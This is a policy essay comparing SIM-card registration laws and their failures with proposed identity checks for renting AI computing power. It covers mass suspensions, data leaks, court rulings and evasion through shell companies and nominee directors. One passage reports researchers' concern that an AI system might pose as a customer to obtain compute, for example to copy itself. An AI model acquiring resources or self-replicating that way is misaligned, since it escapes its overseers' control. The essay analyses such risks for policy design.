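Refugees with valid papers may still be unable to register. Their documents often come from the United Nations or a host country's refugee office, so a check against the national identity database finds no record of them. Better verification can therefore make their position worse, because a clerk who only looks at documents might accept a refugee card that a system requiring a national identity number can't.

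Bangladesh, which verifies SIM cards against its national identity records, barred Rohingya refugees from buying them. Many refugees used cards registered to Bangladeshis instead. In September 2019 the regulator ordered operators to stop selling SIM cards in the refugee camps and to shut down mobile service there. The government excluded the refugees deliberately, citing security, and the registration law gave it a ready way to do so.

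Uganda, by contrast, relaxed its rules, which had excluded many refugees who were still waiting for identity cards. In 2019 the regulator told operators to accept the letters that refugees receive in the meantime. The two cases suggest that governments can avoid much of this exclusion with little difficulty, since they issue or recognize the documents themselves.

### Mass suspensions

The largest losses of service come when a deadline passes. In November 2013, Niger deactivated 1.7 million of its 5.4 million mobile lines, or 31 percent, according to *Niger cuts off third of mobile phones to stop crime*. The government had told people the year before to register. The regulator also banned the sale of SIM cards that were already active.

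In January 2020, Tanzania began cutting off phone lines that people had not registered with a fingerprint and a national identity number. Many people could not register because they had applied for the number but not yet received it. The government had already postponed the deadline by 20 days for this reason.

Nigeria imposed a larger suspension in April 2022, when it barred outgoing calls from more than 70 million lines, over a third of the country's total, because they were not linked to a national identity number. Their users could still receive calls, so the penalty was milder than disconnection, but it was serious for a trader who had to call suppliers.

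#### Counting Mexico's suspended lines

The figures on suspensions under Mexico's register are unusually detailed but confusing. The first deadline, August 15, 2026, was for numbers ending in 0. Two days earlier, Díaz (2026), in *Hasta 8 millones de líneas serán suspendidas por no completar el registro*, reported that more than 8 million lines could lose service. After the deadline, Gutiérrez put the number suspended at 4.4 million, while El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) reported at least 2.5 million users without service.

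The counts differ mainly because they were taken on different dates and only some include lines that the regulator believes nobody uses. La Capital's *Más de 9.6 millones de líneas con terminación “0” ya fueron vinculadas* (2026) gives the regulator's figures for August 19. By then, people had registered and recovered 2.35 million of the suspended lines. The regulator expected about 2.6 million more to return and considered another 2.5 million disused. These add up to about 7.4 million lines initially suspended, close to the forecast, of which about 5.1 million were still suspended on August 19.

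El Financiero's number matches the 2.6 million lines that the regulator expected to return. It excludes disused lines, and El Financiero counts each line as a user, although one person may have several. The 4.4 million figure doesn't exactly match any of these sums, but it is closest to the 5.1 million, so it probably includes disused lines but not those that had already returned.

The same calculation can be done for the next two deadlines with the regulator's figures, which appear in *Reportan 68% de líneas telefónicas registradas con terminación 1* (Saldaña, 2026), *Reportan 68 % de líneas con terminación 1* (Cuarto Poder) and *Más de 4.5 millones de líneas con terminación “2” quedan sin servicio* (Saldaña, 2026).

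| Last digit and date of count | Back in service | Off, expected back | Off, presumed disused | Implied total cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, August 19 | 2.35 million | 2.6 million | 2.5 million | 7.4 million |
| 1, September 3 | 1.16 million | 1.9 million | 2.5 million | 5.6 million |
| 2, September 19 | 1.2 million | 2.05 million | 2.5 million | 5.7 million |

The last column assumes that operators cut off every unregistered line, including disused ones. Counted the same way for both deadlines, suspensions fell by about a quarter, from 7.4 million to 5.6 million. News reports gave figures of 4.4 million and 1.9 million, a fall of more than half, but the 1.9 million leaves out disused lines. People with later digits seem to have registered earlier after seeing the first suspensions, though the change was much smaller than those reports suggested.

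#### How many lines came back

Barrera (2026) reports in *Reactivan más de 3.6 millones de líneas celulares suspendidas* that people had reactivated more than 3.6 million lines ending in 0 by August 27. That is almost half of the lines cut off at the first deadline and nearly three-quarters of those the regulator thought were in use.

Zócalo's *Vinculación de líneas con terminación 3 llega a 87.3%* (2026) reported that more than a million lines were recovered after the fourth deadline. El Imparcial's *La CRT reporta que 9.4 millones de líneas telefónicas terminadas en 5* (2026) gives 424,429 just after the sixth, and Pulso San Luis' *Suman más de 100 millones de líneas registradas* (2026) gives 1.22 million after the seventh. The published counts for six of the first seven deadlines add up to more than 8 million recovered lines. The true total is higher because people kept registering after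 each count.

Service resumes immediately once the customer registers, and the number stays the same. Until then, a suspended line can reach emergency services, a government helpline and the phone company, and it still receives earthquake alerts. Ordinary calls, texts and mobile data stop. Even a few days of suspension could make someone miss a job offer or lock them out of a bank account that sends security codes by text.

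#### People who had registered

Some people lost service even after registering. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Hice el registro y de todas formas mi línea fue suspendida*, reports that Roberto Cruz didn't want to hand over personal data but registered in the last hours before the first deadline. Telcel, the largest operator, confirmed that the registration had succeeded. The next day it told Cruz that the line would lose service within 72 hours because the deadline had passed. From then on the line worked only intermittently.

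Telcel acknowledged failures in its registration platforms, including some that affected prepaid top-ups, and employees of AT&T and Movistar described technical problems at their companies too. Gutiérrez explained that operators built their systems to connect customers and keep them connected, and that suspending millions of lines at once requires several of those systems to change together. Telcel has 53.8 percent of the country's lines. Nobody has published how many it wrongly suspended, but one in every 1,000 of its lines would be close to 80,000.

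Errors like this are hard to find in the official statistics because the regulator's count does not distinguish customers who registered twice because their first attempt failed from those who waited until after the deadline.

### Are the missing lines spare ones?

Defenders of mass suspensions reply that many of the lines have no regular user. Mexico's regulator estimates that 25 million lines nationwide are disused, including SIM cards that came free in packages and were never activated, cards visitors bought for a single trip, and cards bought for a promotion. Defenders expect most people who need their phones to register, and coverage to recover within weeks.

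The claim about recovery has good support. By December 5, with two deadlines still to come, Mexicans had linked 89.9 percent of the lines in the regulator's target, according to El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México* (2026). In Nigeria, the number of unlinked lines fell from more than 70 million in April 2022 to about 12 million in late 2023, although part of that drop must have come from users giving up their lines.

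People also seem to have had many lines they didn't need. The consultancy The Competitive Intelligence Unit found that working lines in Mexico fell from 162 million in December 2025 to 157.1 million in June 2026, before operators had suspended any. Fernando Esquivel, an analyst there, said people had canceled lines they weren't using or had switched from prepaid to monthly plans (Medina, 2026, *Desactivan 4.9 millones de líneas de telefonía móvil en México*).

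However, the 25 million figure is an assumption that makes the results look better. At the second deadline, people had linked 68.7 percent of all lines ending in 1. The share rose to 83.4 percent only because the regulator subtracted 2.5 million lines as disused. It subtracted the same 2.5 million for each of the first three digits, which suggests that it divided a national estimate by ten and did not examine the lines. Operators could check the estimate by counting how many of the suspended lines had made a call or used data in the three months before suspension.

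The 3.6 million lines that came back after the first deadline were clearly not abandoned, since somebody registered them. That leaves about 3.8 million of the original 7.4 million. Some of those were surely unused free SIM cards. Others may have belonged to people who had no accepted document, lived far from a shop or didn't know why their phone had stopped working.

Mexico now has more linked lines than mobile users, but that doesn't show that everybody has a working phone, because a person may register up to ten lines and companies have lines too. If 5 million of the 103.2 million users reported in Periódico Correo had no linked line and the rest averaged 1.1 lines each, the total would be about 108 million, almost exactly the current figure.

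Jentzsch's finding that registration slowed the growth of phone use in sub-Saharan Africa has the same problem, because it relies on subscription counts. Subscription growth would slow whether registration stopped people from getting a first phone or stopped phone owners from buying a second SIM card to use a rival network's cheaper rates. The data end in 2010, when many African mandates were new, so they can't show whether growth later caught up.

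A household survey would be better than any of these counts. Interviewers could ask people who had a phone before the deadline whether they still have one, whose name it is in and, if they lost it, why. Without one, it's reasonable to think that most suspended lines were either spare or soon back in use. The people who remain cut off are probably a small share of all users, though in a country of Mexico's size that can be a million people, and they are likely to be poorer and less able to complain.

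### Students, small firms and researchers who rent computers

Some people who need computing power for honest work would have trouble with an identity check, and they resemble the people excluded by SIM registration. Being refused a cloud server, unlike losing phone service, does not stop anyone from calling a doctor.

A student in Kenya who wants to rent a small server may have a national ID but no passport or credit card. Under the 2024 US proposal, a provider with few African customers would have had little reason to learn what a genuine Kenyan ID card looks like, and might have asked for a passport instead. The student would then have been unable to rent the server despite having valid ID, like a refugee whose valid card can't be read by the phone company's system.

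Small firms have documents but may lack the staff to answer a provider's questions about owners and funding. A start-up with investors in several countries could find it harder to explain its ownership than an established company with one parent. A small firm might lose its first contract because of a three-week delay that would only inconvenience a large company.

Researchers in countries under US export restrictions face a different obstacle, because correct documents disqualify them. A physicist at a Chinese university, for example, can prove their identity and employer. A laboratory renting 16 chips is far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so it should be free to continue, but providers may not want it as a customer.

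### When checking costs more than the customer earns

Banks have a name for dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. They call it de-risking. A bank keeps a customer if the expected profit is larger than the cost of checking that customer plus the expected cost of a mistake:

profit > cost of checks + (chance of a violation × cost of a violation)

Suppose a bank makes $4,000 a year in profit from a money-transfer shop, before spending $1,000 a year to check it. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the shop's account leads to a $10 million fine, the expected cost of fines is $10,000 a year, and the bank loses an average of $7,000 a year by keeping the shop. The bank can't make the account profitable by spending more to reduce the risk, so it closes the account, even though the shop may be completely honest, and it will do the same to every similar shop.

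Banks have dropped customers on a large scale without a legal order to refuse them as a group. In 2013 the British bank Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering. In 2023 the US Treasury named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers.

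The border survey doesn't show how many of the rejected customers were honest, and some were probably laundering money. But when a rule requires banks to assess customers' risk, banks can reject customers to avoid assessing them, and honest people then lose accounts without anyone having looked at their records.

Compute providers would have a similar problem with their smallest customers. If a student pays $5 a month for a server and the provider keeps $1 of that as profit, the provider would need more than three years to recover the cost of an identity check, which the Commerce Department estimates at $39. A customer who rents 1,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each pays about $17.5 million a year, so even a $50,000 investigation would cost less than 0.3 percent of that revenue.

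Under the 2024 proposal, a small American provider facing $1 million in set-up costs could also have avoided many of the duties by serving only Americans.

A high threshold removes most of this problem, since the provider no longer has to check the student. It helps the Chinese laboratory less. It remains unclear whether the November rule counts all of a data center's restricted customers together. If it does, 16 chips for one laboratory could push the operator over the limit. An operator with only a few such customers might refuse them all, even though the rule would allow many of them. BIS could make this less likely by stating that each customer has a separate allowance.

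American sanctions have already had a similar effect on software developers. In July 2019 GitHub, which hosts code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places, and some users lost access to their private projects. GitHub asked the US government for a license to serve developers in Iran, and restored full service there in January 2021.

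## What happens to the registers

The record of an identity check may outlast the phone line or server account it was collected for. Criminals can steal the record, and officials can search it. Courts have disagreed about whether a state may require these records. The European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's phone registration law in 2020, while Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a more intrusive one in 2022.

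### Leaks

On August 31, 2022, someone using the name Bjorka offered Indonesia's SIM registration records for sale on a hacking forum, claiming to have 1,304,401,300 of them in an 87-gigabyte file. Each record held a national identity number, a phone number, the operator's name and the registration date (Tempo, *Kominfo Clarifies Alleged Breach of 1.3 Million SIM Card Data*, 2022). Bjorka said the data came from every operator in the country (Rahayu, Wulan and colleagues, *Data Breaches Continue to Occur*, 2022).

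The stated size is plausible because it works out at about 67 characters per record, roughly what two long numbers, a company name and a date take up in a text file. But a fake file could easily be made the same size, so this doesn't show that the records were genuine.

The file supposedly held more than four records for every line now active in Indonesia. If it was genuine, most of the records must have been duplicates or belonged to lines no longer in use. Someone who bought a SIM card to use for a week in 2018 could then have had their identity number exposed in 2022.

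The communications ministry said it had no application that stored registration data and inferred from Bjorka's sample that the data had come from somewhere else, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ministry denies role in reported leak of 1.3b phone registrations* (2022). The ministry denied responsibility but did not find that the records were false. The regulator then summoned the operators over what Damazo-Santos (2022), in *Indonesia's telco operators summoned over leak of 1.3-billion SIM card registration data*, called the latest massive data breach to hit Indonesia. If Bjorka really had records from every operator, the thief had either broken into several companies or found a place where their records were combined. Better security at the operators would help only in the first case.

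Indonesia's government formed a team to investigate the data leaks while a data protection bill was awaiting its final vote, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't to Form Team to Investigate Data Leaks*. Parliament passed the bill on September 20, 2022, about five years after Indonesia began requiring identity documents for SIM cards. Yulisman (2022), in *Indonesia hunts for Bjorka, hacker selling 1.3b SIM card users' data*, also linked the hacker to leaks of data on 105 million voters. If the voter records included identity numbers, a buyer of both files could have matched names to the phone numbers.

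A leak like this can also make the register less reliable. Before Indonesia introduced its face check, a fraudster with stolen identity numbers needed only the matching family card numbers to register lines in other people's names. The face check makes stolen numbers less useful, but if anyone stores the face data, it also makes a future leak more harmful, because a government can't replace someone's face the way it can replace an identity number.

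There is less evidence about Mexico's first register. Sellers reportedly offered data from it, but there seems to be no public sample or record count to check the claim against. When Mexico abolished the register in 2012, the federal data protection institute had to destroy all the personal data in it, according to Privacy International. Doing so could not remove any copies that people had already sold.

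### Who can search a register

Germany's system is unusually well documented because of the European Court of Human Rights case *Breyer v. Germany*. According to the judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, operators store the data, and the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms regulator, can retrieve entries automatically without the operator noticing. It does this for courts, prosecutors, police, customs investigators, intelligence services, emergency call centers and the financial regulator, without requiring a court order.

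Officials can search with incomplete details or for similar names, so a search can return many people who have nothing to do with the case. Authorities queried 26.6 million data sets in 2008 and 34.8 million in 2015, when the average was about 95,000 a day. These figures include customers on monthly contracts, and one search can return many data sets, so they don't measure how many people the police suspected.

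German authorities searched their register often, but the names they found were not necessarily correct. In 2016 Germany began requiring operators to check an identity document, because false entries had become a "mass phenomenon" and many requests had produced nothing useful. Many of the searches in 2015 therefore relied on a register that lawmakers considered unreliable.

Many other European countries have stricter rules on access. The court's survey of 34 states found that 15 required operators to store prepaid customers' details, and none let the authorities keep their own database of subscribers. Most required an order from a court or prosecutor for access. Only a minority required anyone to tell customers that officials had looked at their data.

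The Global Network Initiative objected in *Expanding State Surveillance* that Mexico's new telecommunications and security laws allow surveillance without a judge's prior approval. It wants Mexico to require judicial authorization before officials can see user data.

### Use against critics

Tanzania has prosecuted critics of the government under its SIM registration rules. In May 2020 the authorities charged the comedian Idris Sultan with failing to register a SIM card that had belonged to someone else and failing to report the change of owner. The charges came after he posted a video of himself laughing at an old photo of President John Magufuli in an oversized suit. The court set a bond of 15 million shillings, or about $6,550.

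In December 2020 Tanzanian police held the Australian women's rights activist Zara Kay for 32 hours. One accusation concerned a social media post about the president's handling of Covid-19, and another was that Kay had used a SIM card registered to a relative. A group supporting Kay called the charges politically motivated.

In both accounts, the police used the registration law itself against a critic and did not search the register to find out who the critic was. The law had made it illegal to use a line in someone else's name, which is very common where one person activates SIM cards for a whole family. Many people therefore break the law, and the authorities can choose which of them to charge.

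Other reports describe what people feared would happen. In July 2021, a few months after Myanmar's military coup, the Norwegian company Telenor agreed to sell its operations there to M1 Group. Campaigners feared that M1 would pass subscribers' call records and location data to the junta. Privacy International said that the identity cards and addresses collected through SIM registration would make people even more vulnerable to arrest. The warning was reasonable, but it did not describe any case of soldiers using the register to arrest someone.

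Privacy International's timeline covers two decades of these laws and contains no clear case of officials using a SIM register to unmask a journalist, lawyer or protester, although the group has good reason to publicize one. Such cases would be hard to find. Germany, for example, doesn't notify people when officials retrieve their details, and a repressive government is even less likely to. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

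#### Registration without asking

In June 2026, Mexican phone users complained of a different misuse of their data. They received messages saying their lines were linked to their population code, the CURP, although they said they had never registered. Gutiérrez (2026), in *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP*, reported complaints from customers of Movistar, Izzi and AT&T. On May 21 the regulator had allowed Movistar and Izzi to register their monthly-plan customers using information the companies already held, without notifying the customers first.

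These customers had given their details to open an account and pay their bills, and the companies reused those details for a crime-fighting register. This saved customers a trip or an online form. But customers who don't know about a registration can't correct it, and an old billing file may list a parent or former partner instead of the person who uses the phone. The reuse also means Mexico's count of linked lines includes some whose users never agreed to link them.

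### Why Germany's law survived

In *Breyer*, users of prepaid cards argued that Germany had no good reason to store their details. They said that people could easily give a false name or use a foreign card, that police had other ways to identify suspects, and that registration had not reduced crime. The court ruled against them by six votes to one.

The court agreed that merely storing the data interfered with private life, so Germany had to justify it. It accepted fighting crime as a legitimate aim. It said that registration "strongly simplifies and accelerates" investigations, and that a law isn't useless just because people can evade it. European countries had no common approach to prepaid cards, so the court gave Germany some freedom to choose its own approach.

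The court then considered how serious the interference was. Operators stored a phone number, name, address, date of birth and contract date, plus the device number if they supplied the phone with the line. The registration law did not require them to record whom people called or where they were. The court concluded that the interference was, "while not trivial, of a rather limited nature," so weaker safeguards could be enough.

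It found several safeguards. Operators had to delete the data at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended, so the details of someone who canceled in March 2026 would be deleted at the end of 2027. An agency needed a legal power to request the data, and a separate provision allowed its release, an arrangement Germany's Constitutional Court had compared to a double door. The requesting agency also had to erase any data it didn't need. The Federal Network Agency logged every automated retrieval, and independent data protection authorities could inspect the logs and hear complaints.

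The ruling is narrower than supporters of registration sometimes suggest. It concerned the law as it stood in 2008, when shops did not have to check an identity document. The court did not consider biometrics, and it declined to decide whether people have a right to communicate anonymously. It accepted that registration helps investigators but did not require evidence that registration reduces crime.

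#### The dissent

Judge Ranzoni agreed that a name and address are not sensitive in themselves, but argued that they give access to data that is. Once police know who owns a number, they can attach that person's name to every call and message they find. The judge also objected that officials could use the data for much more than investigating serious crime, including work by the financial regulator and checks on undeclared labor.

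Judge Ranzoni objected mainly to the safeguards. The agency that wanted the data decided whether its own request was lawful, so "the retrieving authority is its own safeguard." People had little chance to challenge the searches because they did not know about them. Ranzoni thought it unrealistic to expect data protection authorities to review some 35 million data sets a year.

Vermeulen (2020), a legal researcher, agreed with the majority that the interference was limited. Police do need a separate legal basis to obtain call records, and without those records a name shows little about someone's life. But this addresses only the first half of the dissent. Even if each search reveals little, someone independent should be able to check whether officials had a reason for it, and keeping a log doesn't achieve this if nobody has time to read it.

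### Why Mexico's register failed

Mexico's 2021 law would have put every subscriber's name, nationality, identity number, address and biometric data in a register run by the telecom regulator. The Supreme Court declared the whole scheme unconstitutional on April 25, 2022.

In its full judgment, SCJN (2025) gave four reasons for considering the intrusion severe. Together, the data could reveal a great deal about a person. The data went straight to the state. The duty covered almost everyone, since Mexico had 123 million mobile lines, or 98 for every 100 people. The court also found no limit on how long the state could keep personal data, although the law said the record of a removed line would stay for six months.

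The court then applied a proportionality test, under which a measure must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, and have no less harmful alternative that would work as well. The register passed the first two stages. The data protection institute, which had brought one of the two challenges, argued that there was no convincing evidence that such registers reduce extortion or kidnapping. The court replied that a measure only has to help in some way to pass the second stage, and that a list of subscribers could plausibly help to identify criminals.

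The register failed the next stage because the court found that Mexican law already gave investigators less harmful tools that were just as suitable. Operators had to keep records of calls, devices and locations for two years, and investigators could get them with a judge's approval. In urgent cases, or cases such as kidnapping and extortion, a prosecutor could order the data directly and inform a judge within 48 hours.

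According to its press release, SCJN (2022), the court ruled against the register mainly because less harmful alternatives existed, so the register failed the ordinary test for privacy and personal data. The court also set a stricter test for biometric data than for names and addresses, and people often remember the ruling as a rejection of biometrics. But a register without fingerprints or faces might also have failed the ordinary test.

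This part of the reasoning is open to challenge. A location record can show where a prepaid phone was without showing who was holding it, so the existing tools may not identify a caller as quickly as a register would. Two years of records of everyone's calls and movements also reveal more than a list of names, and European courts have treated them that way. The court's argument is strongest if one assumes those records would be kept anyway, because the register would then have added a further intrusion.

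In the summary of *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad 82/2021* (2025), SCJN also warned that collecting this data could let governments monitor people and journalists beyond any legitimate interest. The digital-rights group R3D, quoted in Access Now's *Mexico's president can prevent a privacy disaster*, said that the judges had also considered the lack of a requirement for judicial authorization. Zaldívar, the court's president, agreed with the result but saw further grounds for it; his *Voto concurrente en la acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021* discussed data protection impact assessments, for example.

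Lawyers at the firm ECIJA thought the ruling might affect later plans for mass data collection (Rodríguez, Chacón and colleagues, *Mexico*, 2022). It hasn't stopped the 2026 register so far. In March 2026 a federal court lifted a suspension that had blocked the register, saying that halting registration would harm the public interest, especially in the search for missing people (Biometric Update, *Mexico court clears path for mandatory phone registry linked to biometric CURP*). The decision doesn't settle whether the new law is constitutional.

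### Which features mattered

| | Germany (2020) | Mexico (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Phone number, name, address, date of birth, contract date | Name, nationality, identity number, address, biometrics |
| Who holds it | Operators | The state |
| Access | Agencies with a legal power to ask, with no court order needed | Agencies with a legal power to ask, with no court order needed |
| Retention | Until the end of the year after the contract ends | No general limit |
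| Need | Faster investigations were enough | Less harmful tools already existed |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

One court called the intrusion limited and the other called it severe because the two laws differed in the kind of data collected, who held it and how long they kept it. The rules on access were similar, so they don't explain the different results. The courts also asked different questions about need. The European court did not examine in detail whether German police could manage with other tools, although the applicants had raised the point. Under the Mexican court's test, Germany's law might have failed too.

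Neither court required proof that registration reduces crime, so the argument GSMA and privacy campaigners make most often, that such proof is lacking, decided neither case. Evidence could still have mattered in Mexico when the court compared the register with other tools, for instance if the government had shown that police used subscriber names to solve extortion cases they could not have solved with call records.

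Romania's rulings offer less guidance. In September 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have required buyers of prepaid cards and users of free Wi-Fi to register, according to EDRi's *Romania* (2014). The government tried again with an emergency ordinance in 2019, after the Caracal case, in which a kidnapped teenager had phoned the emergency number for help. The court annulled the entire ordinance, according to APADOR-CH's *CCR ne-a dat dreptate*. EDRi's *Romania* (2020) explains that the second ruling was on procedural grounds. That ruling therefore doesn't show that an ordinary law with good safeguards would fail.

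India's Supreme Court took a more targeted approach in 2018, ruling that people should not have to let operators check their details against Aadhaar, the national identity system, to get a SIM card. The ruling left registration in place but limited the most reliable kind of check, which is close to the opposite of what GSMA recommends.

### A compute customer's file

Phone companies and compute providers both record a customer's name, address and contact details. The compute provider's file can contain much more, such as the ownership details, payment records and access logs in the 2024 US proposal, or the directors' home addresses and project descriptions that Egan and Heim wanted.

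Under the 2024 proposal, the file would have resembled the kinds of data the European court distinguished from Germany's short list. A log of when and from where someone connects reveals habits and movements, which a name and date of birth don't. Ranzoni cited an earlier case about internet users, in which the same court said that a subscriber's name can be inseparable from what that person did online. These rulings don't bind the United States, but the distinction is sensible for anyone writing such a rule.

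The retention rules would also have differed. German operators had to delete subscriber data within two years of the contract's end. The American proposal would have required providers to keep records for at least two years, so a provider could have kept them for ten. That minimum would have helped investigators, but without a maximum, the rule would not have limited how much data a thief could find.

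#### Risks that shrink

A rule with a high threshold would cover far fewer people than Indonesia's phone register, which covers most of the population. If 50 companies rented enough computing power to qualify and each gave details of ten owners and directors, the register would list 500 people. A register that small can't support the general surveillance that worried the Mexican court, and providers don't need those people's fingerprints.

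The danger to journalists and dissidents would also be small, because they don't rent thousands of AI chips. It would be much greater under a rule with no threshold. An opposition group that rents one small server for an anonymous website would leave its payment details and IP addresses in a file, and a government that obtained the file could find out who runs the site.

#### Risks that remain

A leak from a register of compute customers would harm fewer customers than a leak from a SIM register, but it could harm each of them more. Suppose a drug company tells its provider that it needs 4,000 chips for six months to train a model for designing antibodies. A competitor that saw the file would learn the company's plans, approximate budget and schedule. A foreign intelligence service might want the same information about every large AI developer. These files would attract more capable thieves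 than a list of phone numbers would. They would also contain personal data, such as directors' home addresses.

Officials could also reuse the files, as Mexican operators reused billing records. A company that describes its work to satisfy export rules might not expect a tax office or trade negotiator to read the description. A government could prosecute selectively too. Ownership papers go out of date whenever someone sells shares, so it could punish a company it disliked for a late update while ignoring the same mistake by others. Large companies can afford lawyers to fight such a case, but Sultan and Kay's prosecution shows that being charged does harm beyond legal fees.

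Keeping the files with separate providers would limit the damage from one break-in, but it would make it harder to spot a customer who splits an order among several providers. The government could detect split orders by collecting each customer's total use in one place, as one proposal for twice-yearly reports to the US Bureau of Industry and Security would do. The central record would need to contain only customers' identities and totals, so directors' home addresses and project descriptions could stay with the providers.

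## How far the phone evidence carries over to compute

A customer's file is of little use if it names a front for another company, however safely the provider stores it. False names were also the main defect of phone registers. Eight differences between phone lines and computing power affect how likely a compute rule is to fail in the same way. The table assumes a rule that covers only large rentals, like the American rule of November 2026. A rule that covered every small server would share most of SIM registration's problems.

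| Feature | Prepaid phone lines | Large compute rentals | Risk of failure compared with SIM registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | Up to hundreds of millions of lines | Few | Lower |
| Visibility of use | Operators see calling patterns, but most registration laws ignore them | Providers see how many chips a customer uses and for how long | Lower |
| Cost of the service | Often a few dollars | Millions of dollars | Higher |
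| Customer | Usually a person | A company, sometimes with a hidden parent | Higher |
| Purpose of the check | Usually to find a name after a crime | To refuse some customers beforehand | Higher |
| Sellers' incentives | Small commission, little fear of a penalty | Large sale, possibly a very large penalty | Depends on enforcement |
| Resellers | Many shops, usually in the regulator's country | Fewer, but often abroad | Depends on enforcement |
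| Supply abroad | Foreign cards and virtual numbers | Foreign data centers | Lower if the rule follows the chips, otherwise higher |

### Fewer customers, but more providers than in 2023

No regulator can inspect every shop that sells SIM cards, but a regulator could inspect every company able to rent out 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the number needed to reach the November rule's threshold.

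There are more such companies now than in 2023, when Egan and Heim could assume that only a few firms had enough chips to train a leading model. The November threshold is far below that level, and many smaller firms now rent out H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites a price series based on 34 providers in mid-October. Not all of them could supply 760 chips at once, but a regulator should expect to supervise dozens of companies instead of three or four.

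Providers can also keep watching a customer after the identity check. If a furniture importer with two employees orders 760 AI chips, the order is suspicious. But a front company can call itself an AI start-up, and the provider would then expect it to train AI models. A model trained for a hidden parent company may look no different from one a start-up trains for itself, so monitoring is likely to expose fewer nominees at compute providers than at banks.

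### Companies are easier to invent than people

The strictest phone registration systems check a customer's fingerprint or face against a state record. A company has no fingerprint or face, and although a compute provider can check the director's face, that doesn't show who controls the director.

A shell company, which has no real business of its own, costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). Setting one up online takes hours or days. People also hire themselves out as nominee directors of companies they know little about. *Faux corporate directors stand in for fraudsters, despots and spies*, an older Center for Public Integrity investigation, found fees as low as $90. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), describes nominees as a major but underappreciated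 weakness in efforts to identify companies' owners.

The firms that set up these companies are supposed to identify the real owner. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes a test in which researchers posed as consultants from various countries and emailed nearly 3,800 such firms to ask for an untraceable company. About half of the replies didn't ask for certified photo identification, and a quarter didn't ask for photo identification at all. The researchers didn't complete the purchases, and many firms never answered, so we don't know how many would have gone through with a sale. Still, the replies show that a compute provider may receive paperwork from a firm that never learned who its client was.

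Governments have tightened the rules on company ownership since then. Findley and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, and in early results they found no apparent improvement over the decade and a possible decline in performance. The first round did have one encouraging result. Offshore financial centers, which had come under the most pressure to tighten their laws, performed better than larger economies.

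A provider also can't treat every foreign parent or intermediary as a warning sign, because honest companies use them all the time and a front company looks much like an ordinary subsidiary. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue but less than 2 percent of its physical shipments. Singapore attributes the gap to the many multinational companies that buy chips through their offices there and send them elsewhere.

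Egan and Heim also raised the possibility that the customer might be an AI system trying to obtain more computing power, for example to copy itself. The phone debate has no close parallel to this. They wanted providers to make sure that each customer was a legitimate legal entity. If a legal entity costs a few hundred dollars and some sellers don't ask for identification, that check alone would not be much of an obstacle.

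### Refusing a customer beforehand

A phone register with many false names can still be useful. If 70 percent of entries are right, police get the right name for about 70 percent of the numbers they look up, and they can investigate the rest in other ways. Export controls leave less room to correct a mistake. If a provider learns after 90 days that its customer was a front, it can end the service, but it can't take back the model the customer has trained.

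A kidnapper's victim can give the police a phone number to look up, but someone who rents chips under a false name to train a model doesn't usually leave a victim who knows which data center was involved. The provider may never find out either. The government has to rely on the provider's checks, government inspections, or a tip from an employee or competitor.

Refusal also affects honest customers more immediately. An honest company doesn't get its chips if a provider mistakes it for a front, whereas a phone line still works under a loosely checked SIM law even if a clerk misspells the subscriber's name.

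### What sellers stand to lose

South African distributors register SIM cards falsely because each card earns them money and the expected penalty is close to zero. Compute providers earn far more from each customer, so they have a stronger reason to overlook doubts about a customer's owner, but they can also lose more.

Suppose an operator could make a $1 million profit by renting chips to a restricted company, but losing access to new American chips would cost it $100 million. Even a 1 percent chance of being caught and cut off would cancel out the expected profit. The threat of losing access would matter much less to an operator with one large customer and no plans to buy more chips.

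The experiment with company sellers suggests that penalties have to be credible. *Global Shell Games* reports that telling sellers about the rules and the penalties for breaking them didn't change their behavior. Requests for certified identification fell sharply when the supposed customer offered sellers extra money to break the rules. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the same research, concludes that compliance seems to depend on how closely governments regulate and audit the sellers. Compute providers differ from company sellers, but both have to turn away a paying customer to comply.

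Resellers weaken these incentives further. A provider that sells to a reseller sees only the reseller's name, and the reseller may be in a country where the regulator can't inspect it. But there are fewer compute resellers than SIM shops, and the chips stay in a building that somebody can visit. The provider that owns the chips can cut off a reseller at once.

### Price won't deter a large customer

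Running 760 H100s around the clock for 90 days takes 760 × 24 × 90 = 1,641,600 chip-hours, which costs about $3.3 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Recent prices are higher, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for November 28.

| Price used | Per chip-hour | 760 H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | $2.00 | $3.3 million |
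| Completed rentals, mid-October | $2.74 | $4.5 million |
| Implied price, November 28 | $2.95 | $4.8 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $5.8 million |

If a company and a nominee director together cost $5,000, that would be about 0.1 percent of the project's cost at the November price. If lawyers and a convincing office raised the total to $50,000, it would be only 1 percent. The share would be smaller with newer chips, because renting about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, which come close to the same threshold, would cost around $6.8 million for 90 days at November's price of $9.52 per chip per hour.

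A phone number can cost an offender, such as a spammer, a large part of what they expect to earn from it. By contrast, a nominee used to obtain compute would have to cost about $480,000 to take up even a tenth of the budget for 760 H100s. No plausible rule on setting up companies would raise the price that far, so price alone won't deter anyone at this scale.

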